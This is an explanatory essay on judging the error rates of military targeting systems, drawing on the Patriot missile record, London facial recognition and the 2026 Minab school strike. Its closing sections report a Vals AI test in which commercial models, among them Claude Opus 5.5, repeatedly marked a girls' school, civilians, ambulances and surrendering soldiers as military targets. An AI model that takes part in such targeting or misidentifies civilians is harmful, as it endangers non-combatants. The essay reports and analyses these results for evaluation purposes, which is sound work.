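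Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different criticism in the Infobae report, that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual situations and minor incidents. His criticism gained some support in November 2026, when the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that might illegally pass school buses with flashing red lights. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator said most incidents had happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

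Later that month Waymo recalled its software because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and it stopped driving on American freeways while it worked on a fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events, so they would not have raised its injury rate even if its published comparison had included freeways.

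Neither fault shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. But a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, and a fault in one uncommon situation can recur many times before it affects the total. Similarly, the machine's confidence interval and McNemar statistic in the vehicle test would be the same if its 10 false positives were the only 10 school buses in the sample.

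## What 98 percent accuracy means when the system is used

Half the vehicles in the invented test were military, but very few roads have such a high share. Suppose a military uses the machine in a district where only 1 vehicle in 100 is military, and the machine still misclassifies 2 percent of military vehicles and 2 percent of civilian ones. Among 10,000 vehicles, it flags as military 98 of the 100 military vehicles and 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Its accuracy is still 98 percent, but only 33 percent of the vehicles it flags are military.

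A system that never flagged anything would be more accurate. It would miss every military vehicle but classify every civilian one correctly, so it would score 99 percent.

By the same calculation, the analysts, with their 5 percent error rates, would flag 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so 16 percent of their flags would be right. Rejecting the machine because two-thirds of its flags are wrong would be unfair, since five-sixths of the analysts' flags would be wrong. If each examined every vehicle, the machine would put 60 percent fewer civilian vehicles in danger than the analysts would and find three more military ones.

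### Why rare targets produce wrong flags

The 33 percent is the machine's positive predictive value, the same kind of figure as the 90 percent reported for Lavender. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the standard formula. If *π* is the base rate, *s* the share of real targets that the system flags and *q* the share of protected objects that it flags, then

positive predictive value = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *q*(1 − *π*))

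When military targets are rare enough, a system that correctly flags most of them and rarely misidentifies civilians will still flag more civilians than targets.

| Military share of vehicles | Machine's flags that are right | Analysts' flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 84% | 68% |
| 1% | 33% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) does this calculation for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. With a base rate of 17.3 percent for violent reoffending, 47 percent of its warnings were right. The paper projects that that share would fall to 8 percent at a base rate of 2 percent, which is closer to the usual rate for people awaiting trial.

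*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a breast cancer test that catches 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have it. Physicians often mistake the 80 percent for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. An officer told that a system is 98 percent accurate could easily make the same mistake and assume that a vehicle it flags has a 98 percent chance of being a real target.

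If the machine still identified 98 of the district's 100 military vehicles, it could flag only about five of the 9,900 civilian ones for 95 percent of its flags to be right. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent.

The 33 percent figure is uncertain. The test included only 500 civilian vehicles, and the confidence interval for the false positive rate implies 108 to 361 false positives in the district, which would make between 21 and 48 percent of the flags correct. The false positive rate may also be different on ordinary traffic. If the evaluators filled the test with civilian trucks that look like army trucks, a road full of small cars would probably produce fewer false positives.

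A military can raise the base rate before using the machine. If intelligence narrowed the 10,000 vehicles to 1,000 that included all 100 military ones, 84 percent of the machine's flags would be right. Checking the flags afterwards would also help. A second system with the same error rates, but independent errors, would confirm 96 of the 98 correct flags and only 4 of the 198 wrong ones. Checking the same picture again would help much less.

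Police use of live facial recognition in London shows how much an error rate depends on its denominator. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, or about ten false alerts among more than three million faces. The local news site SW Londoner gives a rate of 0.56 percent for 2025, which is still low but nearly 2,000 times higher, apparently because it is a share of alerts instead of faces.

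The British Transport Police also scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, reports one false alert and no correct ones in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate per face was again about 0.0003 percent. One alert is far too few to judge the system by, but this rate was almost the same as that of a system whose alerts were nearly always right.

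### When a lower error rate means more errors

The comparison so far unrealistically assumes that the analysts examine as many vehicles as the machine. Suppose they have time for only 500 of the 10,000, chosen at random. They would flag about five military vehicles and 25 civilian ones. The machine examines all 10,000 and flags 198 civilian vehicles, so it puts eight times as many civilian vehicles in danger despite its lower error rate.

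The machine also finds 98 military vehicles, compared with the analysts' five. It makes about two false positives for each real target, while the analysts make about five. Whether it increases or reduces harm depends on what the military would have done without it. If the military would have hired enough analysts to examine all 10,000 vehicles, the machine prevents nearly 300 false positives. If nobody would have looked at the other 9,500 vehicles, it adds 173 false positives.

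The argument from a track record is based on error rates, so it depends on the amount of work staying the same after the handover. This seems unlikely, because speed is one of the main reasons to use targeting software. A fivefold rise in daily targets, like the one reported for Maven, would cancel out a fivefold reduction in the error rate. In the invented district, the military could keep false positives at 25 by limiting the machine to about 1,250 vehicles, or by waiting for a machine with a false positive rate of 0.25 percent.

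### Weighing the errors

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to treating both kinds of error as equally bad. They point out that in criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

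Evaluators can give each kind of error its own weight instead. Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *m* the share of military vehicles missed, and *C*ₚ and *C*ₙ the harm from one false positive and one false negative. Then

expected harm = *N* × [(1 − *π*) × *q* × *C*ₚ + *π* × *m* × *C*ₙ]

This is the two-label version of expected cost, a measure that *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) recommends for medical images. If both weights are 1, the formula gives the number of errors.

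The next table applies it to the 10,000 vehicles, assuming that every flag leads to a strike and that unexamined military vehicles count as missed. The less serious error has a weight of 1.

| Who examines the vehicles | False positives | False negatives | Harm if a false positive is 10 times worse | Harm if both are equally bad | Harm if a false negative is 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
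| Machine, all 10,000 | 198 | 2 | 1,982 | 200 | 218 |
| Analysts, all 10,000 | 495 | 5 | 4,955 | 500 | 545 |
| Analysts, only 500 | 25 | 95 | 345 | 120 | 975 |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

When the machine and the analysts examine the same vehicles, the machine makes fewer false positives and fewer misses, so it causes less harm however the two errors are weighted. The weights matter when they examine different numbers of vehicles. If a false positive is ten times worse than a miss, the machine causes almost six times as much harm as the slow analysts, and flagging nothing would cause less harm than either. If a miss is ten times worse than a false positive, the machine is the best choice. The machine and the slow analysts cause equal harm when a false positive is a little over half as bad as a miss.

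How much weight to give false positives depends heavily on what a flag leads to. If a flag only sends a second drone to look, a false positive wastes a few minutes of flying, and a list on which one vehicle in three is military would be very useful. If a flag triggers a strike, two out of three strikes would hit a civilian vehicle.

False positives also differ in severity. If each of the 198 civilian vehicles were a car with two people in it, the machine would endanger 396 people. If 20 of them were buses with 40 people each, it would endanger 1,156, though its accuracy and false positive rate would be the same. Evaluators can account for this by calculating the harm separately for cars, buses and ambulances, using a different error rate and weight for each, and adding the results.

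If nobody can say how many missed trucks are as bad as one bombed family, any exact total from the formula should be distrusted. Going back to accuracy would not solve this, because accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad and nobody has defended that ratio. Evaluators can instead try a wide range of weights and report where the preferred option changes, which here is at a little over one half. A commander then has to judge only which side of that point the mission falls on.

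### Moving the threshold

The machine flags any vehicle that scores above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes the machine to miss more real targets. The figures below are invented. They cover the same 10,000 vehicles and assume that the scores of military and civilian vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged (of 100) | Civilian vehicles flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right | Accuracy | Harm if a false positive is 10 times worse |
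|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 495 | 17% | 95.0% | 4,951 |
| As tested | 98 | 198 | 33% | 98.0% | 1,982 |
| Raised | 94 | 50 | 65% | 99.4% | 506 |
| High | 85 | 10 | 89% | 99.8% | 115 |
| Very high | 65 | 1 | 98% | 99.6% | 45 |

Accuracy is highest at the high threshold, but with these weights that setting causes more harm than flagging nothing, which has a harm score of 100. The very high threshold is slightly less accurate and misses more than a third of the military vehicles, but it causes the least harm.

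The best threshold follows from the weights. Suppose a vehicle has a probability *p* of being military. The expected harm of striking it is (1 − *p*) × *C*ₚ, and the expected harm of holding fire is *p* × *C*ₙ. Striking causes less expected harm only if

*p* > *C*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *C*ₙ)

If a false positive is ten times worse than a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. If it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99 percent. The idea that the required evidence should rise with the risk to civilians also appears in military ethics, for example in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021).

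Rules of engagement require "positive identification" of a target, which the ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) explains as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. A person can apply that standard as worded, but in software it has to be expressed as a numerical threshold. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides what counts as reasonable certainty, and a commander should know who set it and what value they chose.

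Analysts also have a threshold, though an unwritten one, and they would flag fewer civilian vehicles if told to be more cautious. A fairer comparison sets the machine to miss 5 percent of military vehicles, as the analysts do. Assuming the same bell curves, the machine would then flag about 70 civilian vehicles in the district, compared with the analysts' 495. That is a bigger advantage than you would expect from the original scores of 98 and 95 percent.

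High thresholds are hard to check with a small test. At the very high setting, the machine would probably make no false positives on 500 civilian vehicles. Even then, by the rule of three, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, which would mean 59 false positives in the district instead of one. Evaluators who expect to use a high threshold need a test with tens of thousands of civilian vehicles, rather than one with equal numbers of civilian and military vehicles.

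### Can the stated confidence be believed?

The rule for choosing a threshold works only if the machine's score is a real probability. This requires the system to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 1 percent of the vehicles in a district were military, a system that gave every vehicle a 1 percent chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

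To measure calibration, evaluators sort predictions into groups by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in group *b* and *n* is the total. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the confidence of neural networks of the time typically differed from their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and was usually too high. They also found that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, reduced one network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 points. It divides the network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. This doesn't change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays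 the same.

Newer research has found exceptions to the claim that modern networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer models and found that they were underconfident on familiar images. One was right 86.2 percent of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6.

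An underconfident targeting system would hold back more often than it needed to, which is usually safer than being overconfident. Expected calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so one system could be much more dangerous than another with the same error. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes a measure that singles out overconfidence.

Calibration corrections fitted on familiar images are less dependable on unfamiliar ones. Hekler and colleagues found that under severe image corruption, every correction they tried worsened one model's calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new medical scanner or a new region. Averaging several models, each adapted from a large pretrained one, gave the best calibration overall.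 Methods that improved calibration in new conditions often worsened it in the old ones.

Object detection software, which a targeting system would need, has similar problems. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of such detectors, reports that their calibration often breaks down in new conditions, and that the breakdown can vary with the class and size of the object. A detector could therefore be well calibrated on trucks but overconfident about motorcycles.

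A change in the base rate spoils calibration even if every vehicle looks the same as it did in the test. Suppose the machine gives a vehicle a 98 percent chance of being military, or odds of 49 to 1, and that this was correct in the test, where half the vehicles were military. In the district, the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the vehicle's odds of being military fall to 49 to 99, a 33 percent chance. To be 91 percent sure there, a commander would need to require about 99.9 percent confidence on the machine's original scale.

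Godau and colleagues measured this effect on 30 medical image tasks. They tuned their models on balanced data, then tried them on data where one class was up to ten times as common as another. The models' accuracy differed from the test score by as much as 18 percentage points. Recalibrating the models with an estimate of the new base rate kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by a quarter on average.

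An army may have little idea how many of the vehicles in a district are military, whereas a hospital can estimate how common a disease is from its records. Counting the vehicles the machine flags does not give a reliable estimate. If it flags 296 of 10,000 vehicles and its false positive rate is somewhere between 1.1 and 3.6 percent, the district could contain about 190 military vehicles or none. Identifying a random sample of vehicles by some other means would be a slower but much safer way to estimate the number.

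### What to report instead of one percentage

The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) asks whether 95 percent accuracy is good enough for life-or-death decisions, and notes that no standard figure exists. A standard figure would not help much, since what is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. A commander needs the error rates separately, with their intervals, and the results they imply for the place and the amount of work planned. For the vehicle test, the main figures would look like this:

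| | Machine | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 2% (1.1 to 3.6%) | 5% (3.4 to 7.3%) |
| False negative rate (95% interval) | 2% (1.1 to 3.6%) | 5% (3.4 to 7.3%) |
| Military share of vehicles, in test and in use | 50%, 1% | 50%, 1% |
| Flags expected to be right in use | 33% | 16% |
| Vehicles to be examined | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected false positives | 198 | 25 |
| Expected military vehicles found (of 100) | 98 | 5 |

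The intervals assume independent cases, so a real report would need wider ones if many vehicles came from the same missions. It would also give the threshold, the software version, the calibration error at the expected base rate, and the number of cases that the machine refused or the referees could not resolve.

London's police already publish something closer to this than most militaries do. For each deployment of live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the threshold, the watchlist size, the true and false alerts and the estimated number of faces scanned. On 6 January in Ilford, the cameras scanned about 18,285 faces in six hours at a threshold of 0.64 and produced 12 alerts, all correct. The record doesn't count people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. The police could estimate that number by adding volunteers to the watchlist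 and having them walk past the cameras, much as evaluators can put their own vehicles in front of a drone.

A test report should also break errors down by group and give the size of each group. The BBC reports that eight of the ten false alerts in London involved black people, and that the police called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from 49 to 94 percent, so whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the three million faces belonged to black people.

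## Whether a test record holds in war

Even a complete test report describes only past cases. A commander wants to know how the system will perform next month, perhaps in another province and against people who are trying to fool it. The argument from a track record assumes that the record will hold when the system is in use.

### From past cases to future ones

Confidence intervals from a test apply to future cases only if the test cases are, in effect, a random sample from a population that includes the future cases. In war this assumption can fail in four ways. Conditions may differ from those of the test, which testers call distribution shift. The enemy may learn to deceive the system. Developers may change the software, or the data it relies on may change or go out of date. And a military may field many identical copies, which can all make the same mistake at once.

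Distribution shift is easiest to handle when the new conditions also occurred in the test, but in different proportions. Suppose the drone in the invented test filmed 900 of the 1,000 vehicles in clear air and 100 through dust, and the machine made 9 errors in clear air and 11 in dust. Its error rates were then 1 percent and 11 percent. Evaluators can estimate its error rate in another place by weighting these rates by the conditions they expect there:

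expected error rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of cases in condition *i* and *e*ᵢ is the error rate in that condition. In a district where half the footage is dusty, the estimated error rate is 6 percent, three times the rate in the test. It is also higher than the analysts' 5 percent, if dust does not affect them. The estimate is rough, because with only 100 dusty cases the true rate could be from about 4 to 10 percent.

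If it never snowed during the test, evaluators have no error rate for snow to put into the formula. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that such gaps are normal for complex autonomous systems. Inputs, missions and internal states can combine in so many ways that nobody can test even a representative sample, and nobody is likely to know how often each combination would occur, even without an enemy. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues recommend using instruments to record how the system reached a decision, and deliberately searching for conditions in which it fails. They do not think this is necessary for simple devices like anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. An image classifier takes in far more information than a brake sensor, so it seems closer to the complex systems.

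### A trial with the wrong camera angle

A system's stated confidence may not fall when conditions change, so evaluators cannot rely on it to warn them of a drop in accuracy. Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021) reports a US Air Force trial that Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. An experimental program first worked with a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting viewpoint. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor that searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, although its stated confidence put the figure at 90 percent.

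That is a gap of about 65 points, compared with the 4 to 10 points that Guo and colleagues found in ordinary neural networks. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The researcher Missy Cummings had described the same weakness in 2020, when she wrote that a system trained on too many images from one vantage point becomes unreliable at others. Developers of driverless cars can collect more data, but a military may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little from other angles.

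Simpson's figures were approximate, and a single experimental program from 2021 is not enough to judge the accuracy of current systems. The trial does show that confidence scores are a poor way to detect distribution shift. Evaluators can instead compare live images with the test images on features such as camera angle, brightness and object size, which requires no reference answers. They can also train the system on data from every province except one, then test it on the one left out. The drop in accuracy gives a rough idea of what to expect in a new place.

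### Patriot's record in 1991

The American Patriot air defence system is a well-documented case of a military trusting an automated weapon because of its record. The Army built it to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to intercept ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War it fired at Iraqi Scud missiles aimed at Saudi Arabia and Israel. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush announced at the Raytheon factory that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). That is 97.6 percent, close to the stipulated 98 percent.

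Patriot's official success rate fell from 100 percent during the war to 96 percent in testimony afterwards, then to 80, 70 and finally 52 percent, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. The Army was highly confident of a kill for only 25 percent of the warheads Patriot targeted. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the evidence for those cases. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9 percent of engagements, and weaker evidence for another 16 percent.

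The true success rate could have been higher than 9 percent, because that figure counts only the cases with strong evidence of success. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine the true rate did not exist.

Wilson's method gives an interval of 88 to 99.6 percent for 41 successes in 42 attempts. The later official figures of 80 percent and below fall outside this interval because it allows only for chance, and the scoring was wrong. Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded near the point where the system had calculated the target to be, so the score depended on Patriot's own calculations rather than an independent check. According to the House committee, the fuse could set off the explosion at up to six times the distance needed for a good chance of destroying the warhead.

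The Army's checks on the ground were not much better. GAO's Richard Davis told Congress in April 1992 that in one of the Army's main sources, a warhead counted as destroyed unless someone had found damage from it, even though some units had not looked. This source relied on a single engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and often reached a site after others had filled in the crater (Davis, 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*). The engineer labelled a photograph of a Scud's fuel tank as a disabled warhead. In another source, operators several times claimed to have destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

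Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT studied television footage of about half the engagements and found no convincing evidence that Patriot had destroyed any warhead. Peter Zimmerman, an analyst who had worked with Raytheon, objected that ordinary video was too slow to show the moment of interception. Postol answered that the median miss was 600 metres, too far to blame on the cameras. Zimmerman still thought Patriot had been modestly successful in Israel, where the Scuds did less damage than he would have expected. The Army could not settle the dispute because it had not installed data recorders on the batteries, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

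In one clear failure, a Patriot battery did not stop a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that a software fault had caused a tracking error that grew the longer the system ran. The battery had been on for more than 100 hours. Testers who restarted the computer every morning could have run thousands of trials without seeing this error become large enough to matter.

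### The trust that followed

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what the Army learned from using the Patriot missile defense system in war. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Crews switched it on in 1991, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

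There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, though Hawley calls them anecdotal. In 1992 he urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious about the automatic mode, without success. This is his own account, written long after events had supported him, but he also set out his concerns in an unpublished paper at the time.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success in Patriot's nine engagements with ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even nine hits out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) summarises a report by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that the missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991. She added that Patriot could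 not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow but considered them somewhat demanding targets, because Patriot had to intercept them at high altitude over a large area.

In the same campaign, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the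 battery's coded query, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. A second code might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement.

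Commanders then put the Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before they fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, this new step caused the first available launcher to fire, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

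### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board task force found three main shortfalls. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, warships and surveillance aircraft lacked a common picture of the sky. Finally, the Army had designed Patriot to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* likewise argues that automating the defence would have made more sense under heavy attack.

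A change in the base rate partly explains this. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights is a false positive rate of about 0.005 percent, which makes Patriot 99.995 percent accurate by the definition used for the vehicle test. Yet 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The rate per flight is rough, since some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several.

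Patriot's tests were very unlikely to reveal errors this rare. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that tests before the war included a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. At the error rate seen in the war, 500 flights would have given testers about a 2 percent chance of seeing at least one mistaken engagement. They would have needed about 61,000 flights for a 95 percent chance.

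Razin and Alexander add that many flights in the war had features that the tests lacked. Testers could have run a much cheaper test by flying one aircraft towards a battery, with the aircraft's identification equipment switched off and the battery's communications cut, and watching what the crew did. Combining a few known faults in this way would probably have taught the Army more than thousands of routine flights, although it would not have produced an error rate.

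Better testing would not have been enough. Exercises had already shown poor identification, and the task force was puzzled that no one had fixed it for good. *Machine Failing* (2024) suggests one reason weapons reach the field with such faults, arguing that accidents are more likely when operators first try a system in its final tests, too late to change the basic design. ARI wants certification before the military awards a contract, so that such weaknesses come to light while developers can still correct them.

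### An enemy who learns

The 1991 war also showed how easily a target can confuse a defence. According to the House committee, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired were aimed at debris or false targets, and much of the debris came from poorly designed Scuds that broke up in flight. An enemy could try to cause the same confusion deliberately.

A silent run does not measure how fighters adapt to the system, because they have no reason to disguise a truck from a classifier that never causes a strike. After the handover they have a strong reason to do so, and they can learn which disguises work by seeing which trucks survive.

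Suppose half the fighters in the invented district start using a disguise that makes the machine miss their vehicles 60 percent of the time. It would miss about 31 of the 100 military vehicles instead of 2. But because the district also contains 9,900 civilian vehicles, overall accuracy would fall only from 98 to 97.7 percent. The misses would also be hard to notice, since the military rarely investigates a vehicle that nobody flagged. An unexplained fall in the number of flags might be the first sign.

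Deception can also increase false positives. An enemy might disguise civilian trucks as military ones, either to make the attacker waste ammunition or to provoke a strike that turns people against the attacker.

A military can test for this by assigning its own team to deceive the system. The team needs time, realistic materials and feedback after each attempt, because a real enemy would have all three. The evaluators should report how quickly the error rate rose as the team learned, as well as the rate on the first day. If a few soldiers with paint and canvas can double the number of misses in a week, three years of good results against enemies who weren't trying to fool the system are much less reassuring.

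### Changes to software and data

Developers often have to change a system when conditions change. In August 1990 Patriot could not engage Iraq's extended-range Scuds, which flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missiles it was designed to stop. Davis reports that the Army and Raytheon modified the software in less than a week. After the first engagements they changed it twice more, to intercept the Scuds higher and to reduce false targets. The wartime results therefore came from several versions, and a single success rate for Patriot would have combined them even if the scoring had been sound.

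An update can also change which cases the machine gets wrong without changing its accuracy. If a new version corrects ten old mistakes and makes ten new ones, it still scores 98 percent, but it may now misidentify ambulances. Evaluators can find such changes by running both versions on the same stored cases and examining every case that only the old version got right, which software engineers call regression testing. A Patriot software test that began in May 2012 ended in January 2013 with its second regression test, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E.

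Even frozen software can become less accurate if it uses stored information about the world. A target database may correctly list a building as a barracks in 2012 and still list it as a barracks after it becomes a school.

### The school in Minab

This may have happened with the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, which a US Tomahawk missile hit in February 2026, on the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

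Anyone who relied on a description from before the wall was using information about ten years or more out of date. That would explain the strike, but the images do not prove it was the cause. The planners might have had a current description but the wrong coordinates, or misread a recent picture.

AI's part in the strike is even less clear. Software may have proposed the building, passed on an old record, or played no role in choosing this target. An AI system was reportedly used in planning, but that is not enough to determine which of these happened. In November, almost nine months after the strike, a Pentagon official still declined to comment because the investigation was continuing.

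If the error did come from an old record, a parallel test could have missed it. Referees who took their reference answers from the same database would have marked the school as a correctly identified military site. To catch such errors, evaluators can date every record, take a random sample of listed targets, and check what each one is now. They should also include many sites whose use has changed, because a sample of ordinary barracks would give the system few chances to make this mistake.

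### The Vals test

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI tested whether commercially available models from eight companies would pick out the same school, and described the work in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). In one part of the study, Vals showed each model real satellite images of the area, taken as recently as 2025, and asked it 32 times to identify military objectives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the 32 trials, more often than any other model, and OpenAI's models never marked it. These figures come from a Bloomberg story that NDTV published as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

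All 32 trials concerned one building, so both results measure how consistently a model gives the same answer about that building, not how often it errs on schools in general. If Vals had used 32 different schools, Opus 5.5 might have marked very few of them, or nearly all. A model might also have learned about this school from news of the strike, which would make the case a less fair test of how it handles new images. OpenAI's zero doesn't justify much confidence either, because three of its models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times when the request took a different form.

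Other parts of the study used mostly artificial drone images based on the war in Ukraine. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. They may behave differently with real images.

Vals mainly investigated whether models would take part in targeting at all. It says it did not specifically evaluate their accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military work. NDTV adds that the researchers left out legal checks and human oversight, and had no access to versions made for government. The study does not show how often a military using these models would strike a school, but it does show that a capable general-purpose model can repeatedly make a grave error on a plain request. That is a good reason not to assume that general ability carries over to targeting.

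An Anthropic spokesperson said that the uses in the study clearly broke the company's rules and that the company bans users who do such things. The spokesperson added that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real operation, and that new safeguards would arrive soon. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals simulated, suspends accounts that break its rules and is developing further safeguards. Google said it had not designed its models for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply. The Pentagon does not comment on outside reports, but an official said it was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

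Vals also found that Anthropic's models had become more prone to military targeting over time. It linked this to a January 2026 revision that made the company's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, more supportive of national security uses. Anthropic did not directly answer questions about the revision's effect. The timing alone does not prove the revision was the cause, but the trend is another reason not to rely on an earlier version's record.

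### Identical copies

If 32 command posts had each used Opus 5.5 to examine those images, the Vals result suggests that about 22 would have marked the same school. Thirty-two analysts might also have made many mistakes, but probably would not have made the same one so often unless they had all trained together or read the same file. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

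An average error rate hides this danger. Suppose 100 analysts each classify one vehicle a day, each with an independent 5 percent chance of error. They make about five errors a day, and a day with 20 or more would occur about once in 10 million days. Suppose instead that 100 copies of a machine do the work. On 98 days out of 100 they make no errors, but on the other two days something they all encounter, such as a new paint scheme, makes all 100 wrong. The copies average two errors a day, which is fewer than the analysts make.

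Real copies would rarely fail so completely, because they would not all receive the same input. But any battery with the same software as the one at Dhahran would presumably have built up the same tracking error if its crew had left it on as long.

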